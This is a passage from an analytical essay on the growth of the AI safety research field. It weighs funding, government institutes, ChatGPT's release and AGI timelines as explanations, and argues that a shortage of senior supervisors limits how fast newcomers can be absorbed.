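Funding is a strong rival explanation for the growth. Coefficient Giving's team for recruiting and training people gave away over $150 million in 2025. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers, about ten times as many as any other philanthropic funder. But donors have beliefs about timelines too. A funder who expects AGI soon could pay for jobs that attract people with no firm view about when it will arrive, much as investors do at the labs.

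Governments created other jobs. Britain's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the American center for AI standards account for 135 of the roughly 1,100 people on McAleese's lists, and all three opened in 2023 or 2024. An official who joined one of them may just have wanted an interesting government job. Frontier labs and Meta account for only 90 of the 604 technical workers, so lab hiring explains little of the growth in McAleese's figures, though it explains much more if OpenAI alone has 200 safety workers.

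Paper counts fit the timing of ChatGPT's release better than the number of organizations does. The number of papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, after researchers had had time to run experiments and get them through review. But the release could have increased the number of safety papers in several ways. It gave researchers a powerful chatbot to attack and study, made language models a fashionable subject, and probably helped shorten AI researchers' timelines in 2023.

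Several well-known forecasters moved their AGI dates later during 2025, yet safety's share of accepted papers still rose from 6.1% that year to 8.3% in 2026. This is only weak evidence against forecasts being the main cause of growth in safety research, because most conference authors probably don't follow those forecasters, and a doctoral student can't switch topics every time the dates change.

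A better test could compare the classified papers on safety with those on ethics and fairness. People who study whether a hiring model discriminates against women have little reason to care whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2060. If their papers increased as quickly after 2022 as those on safety, the popularity of language models would be the simpler explanation for both. If safety papers increased much faster, something specific to safety must have attracted researchers, though it could be funding rather than timelines.

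### Too few people to supervise newcomers

The number of people who want to work on safety may have little effect on how many do. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. According to an April review of the field's hiring needs, 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish technical safety fellowships in 2026, over three times the number of technical workers McAleese counted in 2025. Some fellowships are part-time, and about one fellow in five does more than one. Still, if the listed organizations grow 16–26% a year, they would add only about 100 to 160 technical jobs a year, besides replacing people who leave. Unless universities, labs and other companies hire the rest, programs can't keep placing 80% of their fellows in safety.

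The hiring managers MATS interviewed said the main obstacle in technical work was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. An organization with money to hire may still turn away good applicants because nobody has time to train them, and look instead for people who can work independently from the start. Managers rely heavily on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they trust, which helps explain why fellowships matter so much for getting a job. Internal headcount limits held back some larger organizations that had the capacity to grow.

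Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, and a tenth of the juniors become able to supervise others each year. After a year there are 130 seniors, who can supervise 390 juniors. Since 270 of the original juniors still need supervision, the field has room for 120 newcomers, however many people apply. It grows by 30%, from 400 people to 520. If frontier labs hire away 15 of the 130 seniors, there is room for only 75 newcomers and the field grows by 15%. Higher lab salaries could therefore reduce the number of junior jobs at nonprofits even if no junior researcher got an offer from a lab.

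This limit applies less to universities, where professors already supervise doctoral students and can give them safety topics. That may be another reason papers have increased much faster than staff at safety organizations.

Short timelines could make the shortage worse. A manager who expects AGI by 2030 has less reason to spend a year training someone. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expected AI to surpass top human experts by 2028, and guessed that about half of the people who took up safety in the next year would never catch up with AI at research. The commenter already favored putting less effort into recruiting beginners. Another reader suggested that short timelines might be a reason to do safety work directly instead of recruiting others. The reply was that many newcomers, including some university students, do useful work within a year, so most recruiting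 and training looks worthwhile even on very short timelines.

The people MATS interviewed expected less demand within two to five years for junior researchers who mainly carry out other people's ideas. Senior engineers were already getting much more out of AI coding tools than junior ones, who often accepted bad code without noticing. If that continues, when a student enters AI safety because AGI seems close, employers who also expect AGI soon may prefer to give the work to an AI.
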